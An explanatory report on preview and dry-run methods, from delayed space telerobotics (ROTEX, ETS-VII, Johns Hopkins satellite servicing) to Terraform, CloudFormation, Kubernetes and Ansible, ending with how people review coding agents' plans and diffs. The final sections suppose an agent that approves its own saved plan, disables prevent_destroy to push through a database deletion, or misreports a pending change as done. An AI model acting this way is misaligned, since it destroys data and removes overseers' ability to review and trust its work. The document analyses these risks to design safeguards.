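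A person steered the hand until the cameras could see the object. Computers then took over, partly because people find delayed feedback hard to handle (Fagerer et al., 1994).

The computers had to predict the movements of both the arm and the object. They could work out where the arm would be from the commands already on their way, much as with JPL's phantom robot, but they had to estimate the object's motion from the pictures. That motion was easier to predict because an object floating in orbit with nothing touching it drifts in almost a straight line at a constant speed. A uniform solid of this shape also spins steadily without wobbling, because it is equally hard to turn about any axis through its centre.

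The method was recursive estimation, which means correcting an estimate again and again as new measurements arrive. The computer predicts what the next picture should show, compares the prediction with the real picture and uses the difference to improve the estimate. For position along one direction, the rule is:

corrected position = predicted position + k × (measured position − predicted position)

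The number k, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight each new picture gets. Suppose the computer estimates that the object is at 10 centimetres, moving at 1 centimetre per second. It predicts 11 centimetres for a picture taken one second later, but the picture shows 11.4. If k is 0.5, the computer corrects the position to 11.2 centimetres. Because the object moved further than expected, the computer also raises its estimate of the speed, say to 1.1 centimetres per second.

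The computer then has to allow for the delay. If the round trip takes 6 seconds, a command based on this picture will reach the arm 6 seconds after the picture was taken, when the object should be at 11.2 + 1.1 × 6 = 17.8 centimetres. The old speed would give 17.2 centimetres, and an error of 6 millimetres is large for an object about 2 centimetres across. The real calculation had to cover the object's position and rotation in three dimensions.

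The delay varied as the signals passed through different satellites, so the system measured the round-trip time during the experiment and used it in the prediction. In the example, assuming a delay of 6 seconds when it was actually 7 would put the gripper 1.1 centimetres out, even if the estimated speed were exactly right.

The catch took place on 3 May 1993, while Columbia was over northern Africa. Dyna-Vision reports that automatic control began at 4.8 seconds on the experiment's clock and that the grasp lasted about 11 seconds. With a delay of about 6 seconds, any picture taken in the second half of the grasp arrived too late to influence it. If the object had brushed a finger and changed course then, the computers on the ground couldn't have responded.

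DLR presents the catch as a demonstration of local feedback loops, but it seems better evidence for prediction, because the experiment's vision loop ran through the ground. The catch succeeded because the object's motion was simple enough to predict several seconds ahead. A single catch, after careful preparation in a laboratory, is also little evidence of how often the method would fail.

Reintsema and colleagues suggest that the same principle could be applied directly to satellite repair, to limit the amount of hardware in orbit. This may be optimistic, because the ROTEX team made the object themselves and knew its exact shape, while a damaged satellite may tumble irregularly and have an uncertain distribution of mass.

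### An arm that moves its own base

ROTEX's arm was also attached to a space shuttle, which was far too heavy for the arm to move noticeably. When an arm on a small satellite moves, it pushes the satellite the opposite way. If an arm on a 2,450-kilogram satellite carries a 50-kilogram load 1 metre, measured from the satellite, the satellite shifts by 2 centimetres and may also turn. A simulation that treats the satellite as fixed will put the hand in the wrong place, even if every joint moves exactly as commanded.

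Japan launched ETS-VII, a satellite with such an arm, in November 1997. Operators on the ground worked with a delay of about 7 seconds. In one task, the arm put a peg into a hole while an onboard control loop used compliance to correct errors in the peg's position and angle. Reintsema and colleagues report that force feedback to the operator also helped despite the delay. The Japanese team based this feedback on a model, so the result may not conflict with Sheridan's warning that late forces make a system unstable.

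In April 1999 DLR used the ETS-VII arm to check its models of how an arm's movements move a floating satellite. For much of the experiment, the arm made a series of movements while the system that holds the satellite's orientation was switched off. DLR also tested a way to update its model of the worksite by comparing video from the satellite with images generated from the model.

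## Planning a satellite repair in a virtual copy: the Johns Hopkins experiments

The ROTEX team made the object that their robot caught, but a repair robot has to work on a satellite that somebody else built, usually without planning for repairs. In May 2016 NASA announced Restore-L, a mission in which a spacecraft with two robot arms was to refuel Landsat 7, an Earth-observation satellite in low orbit. *Scene Modeling and Augmented Virtuality Interface for Telerobotic Satellite Servicing* (Vagvolgyi, Pryor and colleagues, 2018) describes how operators on the ground would have to work with a round-trip delay of 2 to 7 seconds. They would need to cut along three sides of a soft box of insulation, known as a hat, that covers the fuel valves. No camera would have a direct view of one of those sides, and payload limits and reliability concerns ruled out adding more cameras.

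Vagvolgyi and colleagues' group at Johns Hopkins University spent about ten years on such problems. The group built a virtual copy of the satellite and the robot, in which the operator plans a movement, watches a simulated robot carry it out and corrects the plan before sending it to the real robot. The system is a preview display, like JPL's rehearsals.

### Building the copy

The robot first moves the camera on its tool around the satellite and takes pictures from several positions. The engineers already have a computer model of the satellite from its design. A person marks recognisable features in the pictures, such as the corner of a panel, and the computer uses where they appear to calculate the satellite's position relative to the robot. Engineers call this step registration. A slightly misplaced mark can make the result inaccurate, so the software combines several viewpoints.

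The design model doesn't include the hat. To add it, the person marks the same corner of the hat in at least two pictures taken from different angles. Each picture gives a line of sight from the camera to the corner, and the corner lies where the lines cross. The lines usually pass close to each other without crossing, so the computer finds the point that fits them best. The person then joins the corners into faces. When JPL's phantom display used a single camera view, it had no second line of sight to check depth.

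The virtual copy shows only objects that are in a design model or that somebody has marked in the pictures. Any other object appears as empty space.

### Delayed video on a three-dimensional model

The best camera for a job is often the one on the robot's tool, but its view is narrow and swings about as the tool moves. The Johns Hopkins software projects the latest picture from this camera onto the three-dimensional model, so the picture of the hat lands on the modelled hat and the operator can look at the result from any side. The software also works out which surfaces block the camera's view, so the picture of the cutter doesn't land on the satellite behind it. Where there is no camera image, the operator still sees the model. The group calls this augmented virtuality because it adds real images to a virtual scene.

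Kazanzides, Vagvolgyi and colleagues write in *Teleoperation and Visualization Interfaces for Remote Intervention in Space* (2021) that the projection also helps operators notice errors in the model. If the real hat has sagged, for instance, its edge in the video won't line up with the modelled edge. An object missing from the model is harder to notice, because the software would spread its picture over whatever modelled surface lies behind it, where the picture might look more like a stain than an obstacle.

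*Experimental Evaluation of Teleoperation Interfaces for Cutting of Satellite Insulation* (2019) reports a test of the projected view with trained NASA robot operators. Only five took part, but according to Kazanzides and colleagues they were the entire target population. Each operator cut along two sides of a mock hat with a 5-second delay, using three arrangements in the same order. Two arrangements used a keyboard, and the third used the control console of a da Vinci surgical robot, which makes the cutter follow the operator's hand.

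| Controls | View | Share of path with every layer cut | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Ordinary video | 95.3% | 44 |
| Keyboard | Video projected onto the model | 99.7% | 35 |
| Surgical console | Video projected onto the model | 91.2% | 18 |

All five operators rated the keyboard with projected video as easiest or tied for easiest. Their ratings can't be credited to the projected view alone, because that arrangement also added keyboard commands that moved the cutter along the planned path. Operators also always used it second, after they had already cut one hat.

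The surgical console was more than twice as fast as the keyboard with ordinary video, but Kazanzides and colleagues don't count this as an improvement. With the keyboard, an operator could type in a position, see a yellow ring where the cutter would go, and press a "move" button only if the ring was in the right place. The console didn't offer this check, which probably explains much of the time saved. The cuts made with the console were also poorer. The operators may have lacked practice with it, since they had used conventional controls for years, but they had already practiced the task because the console trials came last.

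### Planning the whole movement

The yellow ring shows only where a movement will end. The group's planning system, Interactive Planning and Supervised Execution (IPSE), previews the whole route. The operator places a series of waypoints for the tool to pass through. For each one, the operator can ask for a straight line, any route that avoids obstacles, or the route along which they dragged the marker. They can also set the speed.

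The computer joins the waypoints into a continuous movement of the arm's joints. If it can't find a way for the arm to reach a waypoint without hitting something in the model, it marks that part of the plan as invalid. The operator then watches a simulated arm carry out the plan, moves any waypoint that looks wrong and watches again.

Once satisfied with the plan, the operator can send all of it or use a "Step" function, which cuts the plan off at a chosen time and sends only the part before the cut. The arm stops at the end of that part without needing a stop command. Suppose the last 8 centimetres of a plan bring the tool close to the satellite, the arm moves at 2 centimetres per second and the round-trip delay is 5 seconds. If the tool catches on something early on, a stop command will arrive too late, because the arm takes only 4 seconds to finish. If the operator instead sends these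 8 centimetres as four steps of 2 centimetres and checks the video before sending each next step, the arm can't go more than 2 centimetres beyond the point of contact. The three extra checks add at least 15 seconds.

Stepwise execution is a form of move-and-wait, but the operator can use it only for the risky parts of a plan. According to *Interactive Planning and Supervised Execution for High-Risk, High-Latency Teleoperation* (2021), the operator can also pause the robot at any time and return to planning. The robot stops on its own at the end of a step, but a pause command takes effect only after the communication delay.

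### The refuelling experiment

The group tested IPSE on a mock satellite with six people who were familiar with teleoperation, including the da Vinci system. The participants had to pick up a short tube that stood in for a refuelling nozzle and push it at least 3 centimetres into a pipe on the satellite. Magnets held the tube to the arm, so a knock could twist or detach it. The tube was 12.7 millimetres wide and the pipe 14.8, which left about 1 millimetre on each side.

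Each operator did the task once with each of three interfaces:

- **Conventional.** The operator typed in positions, with the yellow ring as a preview, or moved the arm with a 3D mouse.
- **2D planning.** The operator used IPSE with a mouse, a keyboard and ordinary monitors.
- **3D planning.** The operator used IPSE through the stereo screen and hand controls of the da Vinci console.

With all three, the operators watched the real arm move in the projected-video view. Kazanzides and colleagues counted a pickup as a partial success if the tube was crooked, and a refuelling as a partial success if the tube went in less than 3 centimetres. A trial was a failure if the operator thought they could no longer finish it. An experimenter straightened any crooked tube before refuelling began.

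| | Conventional | 2D planning | 3D planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup: full, partial, failed | 4, 2, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 |
| Refuelling: full, partial, failed | 3, 1, 2 | 5, 1, 0 | 3, 0, 3 |
| Mean pickup time (min:sec) | 11:31 | 6:34 | 10:59 |
| Mean refuelling time (min:sec) | 17:35 | 12:18 | 30:22 |
| Mean difficulty (1 = easiest, 5 = hardest) | 3.5 | 1.7 | 4.5 |

The times cover only successful trials, so the refuelling time for 3D planning comes from three people.

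Six operators are too few to establish a difference in success rates. If 2D planning and the conventional interface were equally good, and 8 of their 12 refuelling trials would have succeeded fully with either one, chance alone would split those successes five to three, or more unevenly, more than half the time. Even a gap as wide as the largest one, between no failures with 2D planning and three with 3D planning, would arise by chance about 18 percent of the time. These figures are rough because they treat the trials as independent, although the same six people used every interface. The difficulty ratings differ more clearly, but they measure how hard the work felt to the operators and can't show whether it was safer.

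According to the abstract of the original paper, which describes the experiment as a pilot study, operators preferred IPSE to the conventional interface and were more successful with it. In refuelling, this was true only of the 2D version. Operators found 3D planning harder to use than the conventional interface, and although the same number fully succeeded with each, one more failed with 3D planning.

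Both versions of IPSE had the same planner and the same model, so the preview can't explain the difference between them. Kazanzides and colleagues point to the controls. With a keyboard, the operator could move the tube by an exact distance relative to the pipe, which the da Vinci interface didn't allow. Several operators found the 3D version well suited to large movements, such as the trip to the tool station. An operator who sees in a preview that a tube is 2 millimetres too far left also needs controls precise enough to correct it.

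### The tool holder that wasn't in the model

In four of the five failed trials, the operator knocked the tube off its magnets by hitting an obstacle. In three of those four, the obstacle was the holder the arm had just taken the tube from. The operators could see the holder when the experimenters introduced the task, but the virtual model didn't include it. Contact with the holder also knocked the tube crooked in two trials that still succeeded at least partly.

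The planner checked for collisions only with modelled objects, so it couldn't detect a collision with the holder, which wasn't in the model. A route through the holder would have passed the check, and in the preview the arm would have appeared to move through empty space. The planner may even have generated such a route itself when an operator asked for any path that avoided obstacles.

Kazanzides and colleagues suggest that the virtual environment may have made things worse, because operators expected every collision to be visible in it or detected by IPSE. If so, the operators treated empty space in the model as evidence that the real space was empty, although a space containing an unmodelled object would have looked the same in the preview.

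This is a conjecture that the published results can't confirm. Two of the five failures happened with the conventional interface and three with 3D planning, so at least one of the three collisions with the holder must have happened with 3D planning. Kazanzides and colleagues don't report the collisions by interface. If all three happened with 3D planning, the conjecture would look fairly strong. If only one did, the other two happened to people who weren't using the planner or its collision check, although they did watch the arm move in the projected-video view.

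A simpler explanation may be that the operators forgot about the holder, or that it was outside the camera's narrow view when the arm hit it. To test the conjecture, the group could have clearly warned some operators that the model was incomplete, or recorded how often they looked at the ordinary video before sending a plan. Whatever the operators believed, the preview could not have shown them this collision.

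Unlike the shifted parts that ROTEX's sensors could allow for, the missing holder had no expected position in the model. A stepwise plan might have limited the damage, but only if the operator had thought this part of the route risky enough to divide into steps.

### The same task with a headset

In a follow-up experiment, Pryor, Wang and colleagues replaced the da Vinci console with a Meta Quest 2, a consumer virtual-reality headset with hand controllers (*A Virtual Reality Planning Environment for High-Risk, High-Latency Teleoperation*, 2023). The new version let operators adjust waypoints precisely, by moving them along one direction at a time or by enlarging the scene so that a large hand movement shifted a waypoint only slightly. It also showed two models of the arm to make the preview easier to tell apart from the real robot's position. One stayed where the delayed data had last placed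 the real arm, while the other acted out the plan. The operator could move back and forth through the plan with a sliding bar, as with a video.

Nine operators did the task with a 5-second delay, once with the headset and once with the 2D version of IPSE, in random order. All nine succeeded with both. Two knocked the tube crooked with the headset and one with the 2D version, each on their first trial, but they still inserted it.

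| | 2D planning | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean workload score | 3.21 | 2.39 |
| Mean difficulty (1 = easiest, 5 = hardest) | 2.56 | 1.56 |
| Mean pickup time (seconds) | 250 | 198 |
| Mean refuelling time (seconds) | 740 | 575 |

The workload score comes from a standard NASA questionnaire. The lower score with the headset is suggestive. Its p-value is 0.070, so a difference this large would arise about 7 percent of the time if the headset had no effect. The p-value for difficulty is 0.081. Both miss the usual threshold of 0.05, and the evidence that the headset saves time is weaker still.

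The interfaces may still differ in safety despite their equal success, because an interface that failed one time in five would still produce nine successes in a row about 13 percent of the time. It's also unclear why the earlier failures disappeared, because the team had redesigned the tool holder and tested no condition without a planned preview.

Pryor and colleagues estimate that registration still left the modelled satellite 3 to 5 millimetres out of place, more than the gap between the tube and the pipe. An operator who relied only on the virtual scene could have lined the tube up perfectly there and hit the rim of the real pipe. The operators therefore had to check the final alignment on the camera images, as in the ultrasound study. They could allow for this error, unlike the missing holder, because they could compare the positions of the modelled and real pipes.

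### Checking a cut while it happens

IPSE can preview movements defined by position, but not a cut, because the result of a cut also depends on force. The virtual hat consists of outer faces without thickness or stiffness, so it would look the same whether the insulation had 23 layers, as in a single sheet, or as many as 95, as at the corners, where it is folded and taped. It also doesn't show whether the tape will part cleanly, bunch up in front of the blade or tear. Kazanzides and colleagues write that a useful preview would need accurate shapes, accurate material properties and a realistic simulation of forces.

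The group used a method closer to teleprogramming for a different cutting job, in which a fixed blade slices the tape around a flat patch of insulation. The operator slides a simulated blade along a simulated plane. A few seconds later, the real robot repeats the movement, with a force sensor helping it keep steady pressure on the surface. In a test, 20 students reported a lower workload with this method than with direct control, but it had no significant effect on the number of failures, the speed or the straightness of the cut.

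The robot also needs to detect when a cut is going wrong. In the same test, students cut at an average of 1.76 millimetres per second with a 4-second delay. At that speed, the blade would travel another 7 millimetres after a fault before a stop command arrived, even if the operator reacted instantly. Kandaswamy, Xia and Kazanzides therefore proposed, in *Strategies and models for cutting satellite insulation in telerobotic servicing missions* (2014), that the robot predict the cutting force and stop itself if the measured force doesn't match.

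The prediction is a simple sum:

expected force = 0.56 × normal force + 4 newtons

The expected force is the resistance to the blade's forward movement, and the normal force is how hard the blade presses on the surface. The first term is friction, which the group measured by sliding the blade along the tape without cutting. They then measured the force during a cut and subtracted the friction, which left about 4 newtons for the cutting. They found that they could detect many faults by flagging any force more than 30 percent above or below the prediction.

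If the blade presses with 10 newtons, the expected force is 5.6 + 4 = 9.6 newtons, and the monitor accepts anything from about 6.7 to 12.5. A higher force suggests the tape has bunched up, or the blade has sunk into the insulation or hit something hard. A lower force suggests the tape has torn or the blade has slipped out of the seam. A blade that slides without cutting should meet only the 5.6 newtons of friction, so the monitor would flag it.

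A percentage band becomes less sensitive as the pressure rises. At 20 newtons, the expected force is 15.2 newtons and the lower limit is about 10.6. Friction alone accounts for 11.2 newtons, so a blade that had stopped cutting would pass as normal. By the same arithmetic, the monitor would miss this fault at any pressure above about 17 newtons.

The numbers 0.56 and 4 also came from tests on the ground, and years in space may change the insulation. In *Parameter Estimation and Anomaly Detection while Cutting Insulation during Telerobotic Satellite Servicing* (2015), Li and Kazanzides had the software re-estimate both numbers during the cut, much as ROTEX's computers updated their estimate of the floating object's motion. They also replaced the percentage band with a fixed limit of 1.8 newtons either side of the prediction. In theory, this limit should catch a blade that has stopped cutting,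 whatever the pressure, because the missing cutting force is about 4 newtons.

Li and Kazanzides tested the monitor on 22 trials by comparing its alarms with visible faults. The video showed 99 cases of bunching, tearing or slipping. The monitor missed 4 of them and raised 10 false alarms, some of which may have been real faults beneath the surface. It caught all 17 obstructions that required the operator to act. The researchers also counted an alarm as correct if it came up to three seconds before a fault became visible, since a fault may begin before anyone can see it. This made the comparison somewhat generous.

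Two of the four missed faults happened while the blade was moving so slowly that the software had stopped making predictions. In a third, the insulation bunched up gradually. The software treated the rising force as a change in the material and raised its prediction to match, so the difference never reached 1.8 newtons. Updating the predictions more slowly would make such faults easier to catch but would cause more false alarms where the insulation varies.

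## Dry runs in infrastructure tools: what they compute and what they leave out

Before anyone could preview a movement, the Johns Hopkins team had to work out from photographs where the satellite was and add the parts missing from the satellite's design model. The preparation is easier for an engineer who manages rented servers, because a program can look up what the customer is renting from the cloud provider. Many server management tools use this information to offer a dry run, which reports what the tool would change without changing it. An AI agent can run the same commands as the engineer.

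### How Terraform makes a plan

HashiCorp's Terraform sets up resources, such as servers, databases and file storage, on cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). An engineer writes text files, called the configuration, that describe which resources should exist. Terraform keeps a state file that records the resources it already manages.

The preview comes from the "plan" command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform makes a plan in three steps:

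1. It looks up the current settings of every resource in the state file and brings the record up to date, a step known as refreshing.
2. It compares the configuration with the refreshed record.
3. It lists the actions that would make the real resources match the configuration.

Suppose the configuration describes three servers and a storage bucket, while the record contains two of those servers and an old database. The plan will propose creating one server and the bucket and deleting the database, and will end with the line "2 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy".

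Terraform refreshes only the resources in its own record. If a colleague set up a second database by hand, the plan won't show it, even if the planned changes would cut off its network connection. The database is missing from Terraform's record, just as the tool holder was missing from the Johns Hopkins model.

Terraform does label one kind of gap, the values that don't exist until the cloud provider creates the resource. The plan shows these as "known after apply". In HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, the unknown values for a new server include its availability zone (the group of data centres it will run in) and whether it will have a public internet address. One unknown value can also make others unknown. If a firewall rule admits traffic from the new server's address, the plan can show that the rule will exist, but not which address it will admit. A reviewer can at least see that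 these values are missing and check them afterwards.

An engineer can save the plan to a file and apply it later. Terraform then performs only the actions listed in the file. Without a saved file, the "apply" command makes a new plan and asks for approval. If a team approves a plan on Monday and someone runs "apply" without the saved file on Tuesday, the new plan may be different. HashiCorp therefore advises engineers to check the final plan even if they have already reviewed an earlier one.

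### One changed line that replaces a database

In *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance`*, a user on HashiCorp's forum wanted to encrypt an existing AWS database. They added the line `storage_encrypted = true` to the configuration, and Terraform's plan was to destroy the database. Someone replied that the AWS provider, the plug-in through which Terraform controls AWS, was written to delete and recreate a database whenever this setting changes.

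For a database called "accounts", the relevant part of such a plan would look roughly like this:

```
  # aws_db_instance.accounts must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "accounts" {
      ~ id                = "db-7Q2" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
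```

The reader has to notice the symbol `-/+`, which means "destroy and then create", and the words "forces replacement". The summary on the last line is easy to misread. The engineer changed one setting, but Terraform counts a replacement as one addition and one deletion, so the summary shows zero changes.

The plan also covers only the database's settings, not the customer records inside it. The replacement would normally start empty. AWS's *class CfnDBInstance (construct)* warns that AWS's own deployment tool deletes the original database and leaves an empty one in its place unless the engineer names a snapshot, or saved copy, to restore.

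Other settings determine whether any copy of the old data survives. According to AWS's *DeleteDBInstance*, deleting a database also removes its automated backups by default, and AWS takes no final snapshot if the request is set to skip it. The forum user's configuration was set to skip it. Terraform would have hidden that setting because it hadn't changed, so a reviewer would have had to open the configuration to find out that the data was about to be lost.

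The plan doesn't show how long the outage will last either. Terraform deletes a database marked `-/+` before it starts creating the replacement, and creating one takes five to seven minutes in HashiCorp's *Manage AWS RDS instances*.

The forum user was unlikely to lose the database, because they had marked it with `prevent_destroy`. This makes Terraform reject any plan that would delete the resource, whether or not anyone notices the symbol. They had also turned on deletion protection, which blocks deletion in AWS itself.

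A replacement can also appear in the plan for an unrelated edit. In *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, another forum user reports that a minor change that didn't touch the database produced a plan to destroy and recreate it. The only cause they could find was that the configuration specified encryption, but the database was created from an unencrypted snapshot. A reviewer who read only the part of the plan about the new edit would have missed the deletion.

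### When the resources change after the plan

A refreshed plan is accurate only for the moment of the refresh. HashiCorp's *Apply Terraform configuration* demonstrates this with a deliberate mistake. The engineer saves a plan to upload a file to a storage bucket, deletes the bucket without using Terraform, and then applies the plan. Terraform attempts the upload, and AWS returns an error because the bucket doesn't exist. When the engineer creates a new plan, Terraform detects the deletion and lists both the bucket and the file for creation.

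Drift is a change in the real environment after the state used for the preview was recorded. ROTEX's gripper could correct for a part that had shifted because it measured the distance again just before closing. Terraform, by contrast, doesn't refresh its state again before applying a saved plan.

Terraform checks whether a saved plan is stale, but only against its own record, the state file. In *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a forum thread started by the user kansberry, a reply explains that every version of the state file has a serial number, which increases when Terraform saves new contents. Terraform copies this number into the plan and does not apply the plan if the number no longer matches the state file's.

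Suppose an engineer saves a plan when the serial number is 41. If a colleague then changes a server through Terraform, the number rises to 42 and Terraform rejects the plan. If the colleague makes the same change on AWS's website, the number stays at 41 and Terraform applies the plan. The check catches conflicts between Terraform users but misses changes made by hand, as in the bucket example. It can also reject a plan that is still correct, since the colleague may have changed something unrelated.

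When a plan is stale, Terraform can't show the engineer what has changed. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests making a new plan, printing both plans as text and comparing them.

The missing bucket produced an error, but drift can also make a harmful change look harmless. This can happen in CloudFormation, AWS's deployment tool, where users describe their resources in a template and preview an update with a change set. AWS's *Using drift-aware change sets* explains that an ordinary change set compares the new template with the last one deployed and ignores anything changed by hand in between.

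AWS gives the example of a small program deployed with 128 megabytes of memory. During an outage, an engineer raises this to 512 on AWS's website. Another developer, who doesn't know about the fix, later sets the template to 256. An ordinary change set compares 128 with 256, so the update appears to double the memory when it would actually halve it, and the outage might return.

In November 2025 AWS (2025) introduced drift-aware change sets, which also look up the live settings. In the example, the developer would see all three values and could cancel the update. Terraform's ordinary plan should catch the same mistake because it refreshes first, unless the engineer turns refreshing off to save time. HashiCorp warns that skipping the refresh can make a plan incomplete or incorrect.

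The newer change sets still have gaps. For some resource types, CloudFormation falls back on the old comparison, and for passwords and other secrets it compares against the last deployed value. It also reads the live settings when it creates the change set, so changes made by hand afterward won't appear. An engineer can leave less time for such changes by creating the change set immediately before the update, but a person still needs time to read it.

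### Failures that appear only when the change runs

Even without drift, a correct plan can fail when applied because Terraform lacks the necessary permissions. Terraform mostly needs read permission to make a plan, but to apply it, it also needs permission to create, change or delete resources. An agent with read-only access could therefore produce a plan that looks good but that it can't carry out.

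HashiCorp lists common causes of errors during "apply", including changes made outside Terraform, network faults, duplicate names, resource limits and bugs in Terraform or its providers. A resource limit, or quota, caps how much of something a customer may have. If a company has a quota of 20 servers and already has 18, a plan to add three will fail. A plan to add two could pass a quota check and still fail, because a colleague could start another server before the plan runs.

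The plan itself can be wrong if the tool lacks permission to read existing resources. HashiCorp's *Running a Terraform code on HCP Terraform Enterprise* describes a case where one provider lacked the access needed to look them up. Terraform treated the resources as missing and proposed to create them again. This resembles the mistake of a planner that treats an unmapped area as empty, except that the state file had already recorded these resources.

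AWS's *Update CloudFormation stacks using change sets* warns that a change set, which previews an update, doesn't guarantee that the update will succeed. AWS now tests for some common problems while it creates the change set. The first three tests, which AWS (2025) announced in November 2025, look for invalid settings, names already in use and attempts to delete a storage bucket that still contains files. The current guide lists others, including one for quotas.

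A failed test doesn't always stop the update. AWS explains that CloudFormation blocks a change set with invalid settings or a name conflict, but only warns about some other problems, including quotas and non-empty buckets.

If Terraform reaches an error partway through a plan, it records what it has done and stops, without undoing the earlier steps. In the database example, Terraform might delete the old database and then fail to create the new one because of a quota. The company would be left with no database, although every action in the plan had looked possible. CloudFormation tries to reverse a failed update. With a drift-aware change set, it restores the settings that were live before the update, but restoring settings doesn't recover deleted data.

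Terraform can also report a successful "apply" before the change takes effect. In HashiCorp's database tutorial, the engineer increases the storage from 5 to 10 gigabytes and Terraform reports success, but AWS delays the change until its next scheduled maintenance period. Running "plan" again shows that the increase is still pending. An agent that read only the success message would wrongly report that the storage had been increased.

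This documentation shows that a clean plan can fail, but none of it gives a failure rate. A team would need its own records to know whether this happens once in ten runs or once in a thousand. The rate probably differs a great deal between a team that makes every change through Terraform and one that often makes changes by hand.

### Steps that are hard to simulate

A dry run can be more faithful if the real system performs every step except the last. Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a group of machines, takes this approach. A user sends a description of what should run, such as three copies of a web server, to a central program, the API server. The API server checks and stores the description, and other parts of Kubernetes then start the copies.

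Kubernetes offers two kinds of dry run. The client-side version prepares the resource description on the user's computer and prints it without sending it to the server. It can catch a badly written file, but not a violation of a rule that exists only on the server. In the server-side version, the API server receives the request, fills in default values and applies its usual checks, but doesn't store the result, as Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run* explains.

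Those checks can have side effects. An organisation can add a webhook, which makes the API server call another program before it accepts a request. Suppose a company's webhook checks each new web server against a budget and adds its cost to a bill. If the webhook ran normally during a dry run, the company would be charged for a server that never existed. If Kubernetes skipped the webhook, the dry run might approve a request that the budget check would reject.

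Kubernetes avoids both errors by requiring these webhooks to declare that they have no side effects during a dry run (Kubernetes, 2019). Its design document, *KEP-576*, has the API server reject the whole dry run if it reaches a webhook that doesn't support dry runs. The company could rewrite its webhook to check the budget during a dry run without adding to the bill. However, Kubernetes relies on the webhook's declaration, so a false declaration could still lead to real charges.

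Refusing a dry run is inconvenient but safer than showing a result that silently omits a check. The same document lists some built-in Kubernetes checks that might have side effects, including one that enforces quotas. The developers had to review all the built-in checks and change any that would have behaved wrongly in a dry run.

The server-side dry run still ends before anything starts. It doesn't find a machine with enough free memory, download the web server's program or check that the program runs. If the user misspells the program's name, the description may pass every check, and the mistake will appear only when Kubernetes tries to download the program.

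Ansible, another tool for managing servers, works through a list of tasks in order. Its check mode reports what each task would change. But it doesn't keep a simulated copy of the server, so it checks each task against the server as it is now instead of as the earlier tasks would have left it.

Suppose the first task creates a folder and the second copies a file into it. In check mode, Ansible reports that it would create the folder but doesn't create it. The second task may then fail because the folder doesn't exist, although both would succeed in a real run. Check mode can also miss a real failure. If the first task would delete a folder that the second one needs, the folder is still there during the check, and Ansible may report no problem.

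Commands are even harder to preview, because a command can do almost anything and Ansible has no general way to predict its effect. Check mode normally skips them. If a later task depends on a skipped command's output, Ansible may skip that task too or stop with an error. An engineer can mark a command to run even in check mode, which is useful if it only reads information, but any changes it makes during the dry run are real.

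Terraform handles dependent steps better than check mode does because it works out one resource's planned settings before it plans the next, and marks any settings it can't work out as unknown. It can do this because providers describe each type of resource in advance. JPL's simulated arms had a similar advantage, since each movement in a rehearsal began where the last one had ended.

### When an agent reads the plan

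An agent can use a dry run much as an engineer does, by making a plan, reading it and deciding whether to continue. Agent-First CLI's *Faithful Dry Run*, an undated guideline for people who build tools and agents, recommends that each dry run state how much it has checked. It proposes the label "syntax" for a dry run that examines only the command and its settings, and "state" for one that also checks the live system, as Terraform's does. It also recommends adding "unsimulated" if some effect can't be previewed.

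The guideline also recommends using the same code for the dry run and the real run, with a switch that blocks only the side effects. If developers write the two separately, they may update one and forget the other. For agents, it suggests comparing a tool's previews with its real results on a test system before relying on the previews. The advice is sensible, but the guideline offers no data on how well agents follow it. It also cites no source for its claim that Terraform's plans once left out changes that providers worked out during "apply".

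Terraform can export a plan in a structured format, so a program can make some checks more reliably than a person reading the plan. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the entry for a replaced resource contains the actions "delete" and "create" and gives the reason that Terraform couldn't update it in place. A short program could reject any plan that contains "delete" for a database. Terraform's numerical exit code is much less useful here, because code 2 means only that the plan contains changes, whether they rename a label or delete the company's accounts.

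The exported plan can also expose secrets. Terraform hides a password marked as sensitive when it prints a plan on the screen, but the tutorial shows that the export contains the full password. If an agent reads the whole file, it sends the password to its language model. A separate program could remove such values first, or give the agent only the list of actions.

Saved plans create a further risk because Terraform applies them without asking a person for approval. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that passing Terraform the plan file counts as approval. An agent that can both create and apply saved plans can therefore approve its own plan. HashiCorp designed this for automated systems in which the review happens elsewhere, so a team has to add that review itself.

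`prevent_destroy` also cannot fully protect a database from an agent that can edit the configuration. The error message that the forum user received lists disabling the setting as one way to continue. An agent trying to finish its task might do so, then make a new plan and apply it.

A team can reduce both risks by letting the agent make plans but not change the real resources. A person then reviews the saved plan, and a separate program applies that exact file with credentials the agent can't use. This stops the agent from approving its own work, but a tired reviewer can still miss the `-/+`.

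## Diffs and plans shown for approval: what people catch when they review an agent's work

A dry run can save a database only if someone notices the line showing that it would be replaced. Coding agents, which write and change programs, also depend on users reading previews carefully. Before the agent edits a file, the user may see a diff, which lists the exact lines the edit would remove and add. The user may also see a command before the agent runs it, or a plan in ordinary prose before the agent starts a longer job.

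### What the user approves

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several modes that set how often it stops for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that in Manual mode the agent can read files freely but must ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. *3.3 Code modes and extras*, a course for new users, explains that the user sees each edit as a diff and accepts or rejects it. Each approval covers the text of one edit or command. The agent then chooses its next action, which the user reviews separately.

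In plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but it normally can't edit the program until the user approves. Anthropic gives the user three possible answers:

- Approve the plan and let the agent continue in auto mode.
- Approve the plan but review each edit.
- Keep planning, and tell the agent what to change.

The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor before approving it. Shift+Tab usually switches between modes, but it approves the plan if the approval prompt is open, so the user could approve a plan by accident.

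An agent's approved plan leaves much more undecided than a saved Terraform plan, which lists every action Terraform will attempt. Suppose an engineer approves a plan to "make the clean-up script work on both servers". The agent still has to decide which lines to write. If the engineer chose to review each edit, those lines will appear as a diff. In auto mode, a second language model reviews many of the agent's actions in place of the user. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that edits inside the project folder skip this review, because the user can inspect them later. The engineer might therefore never see the new lines.

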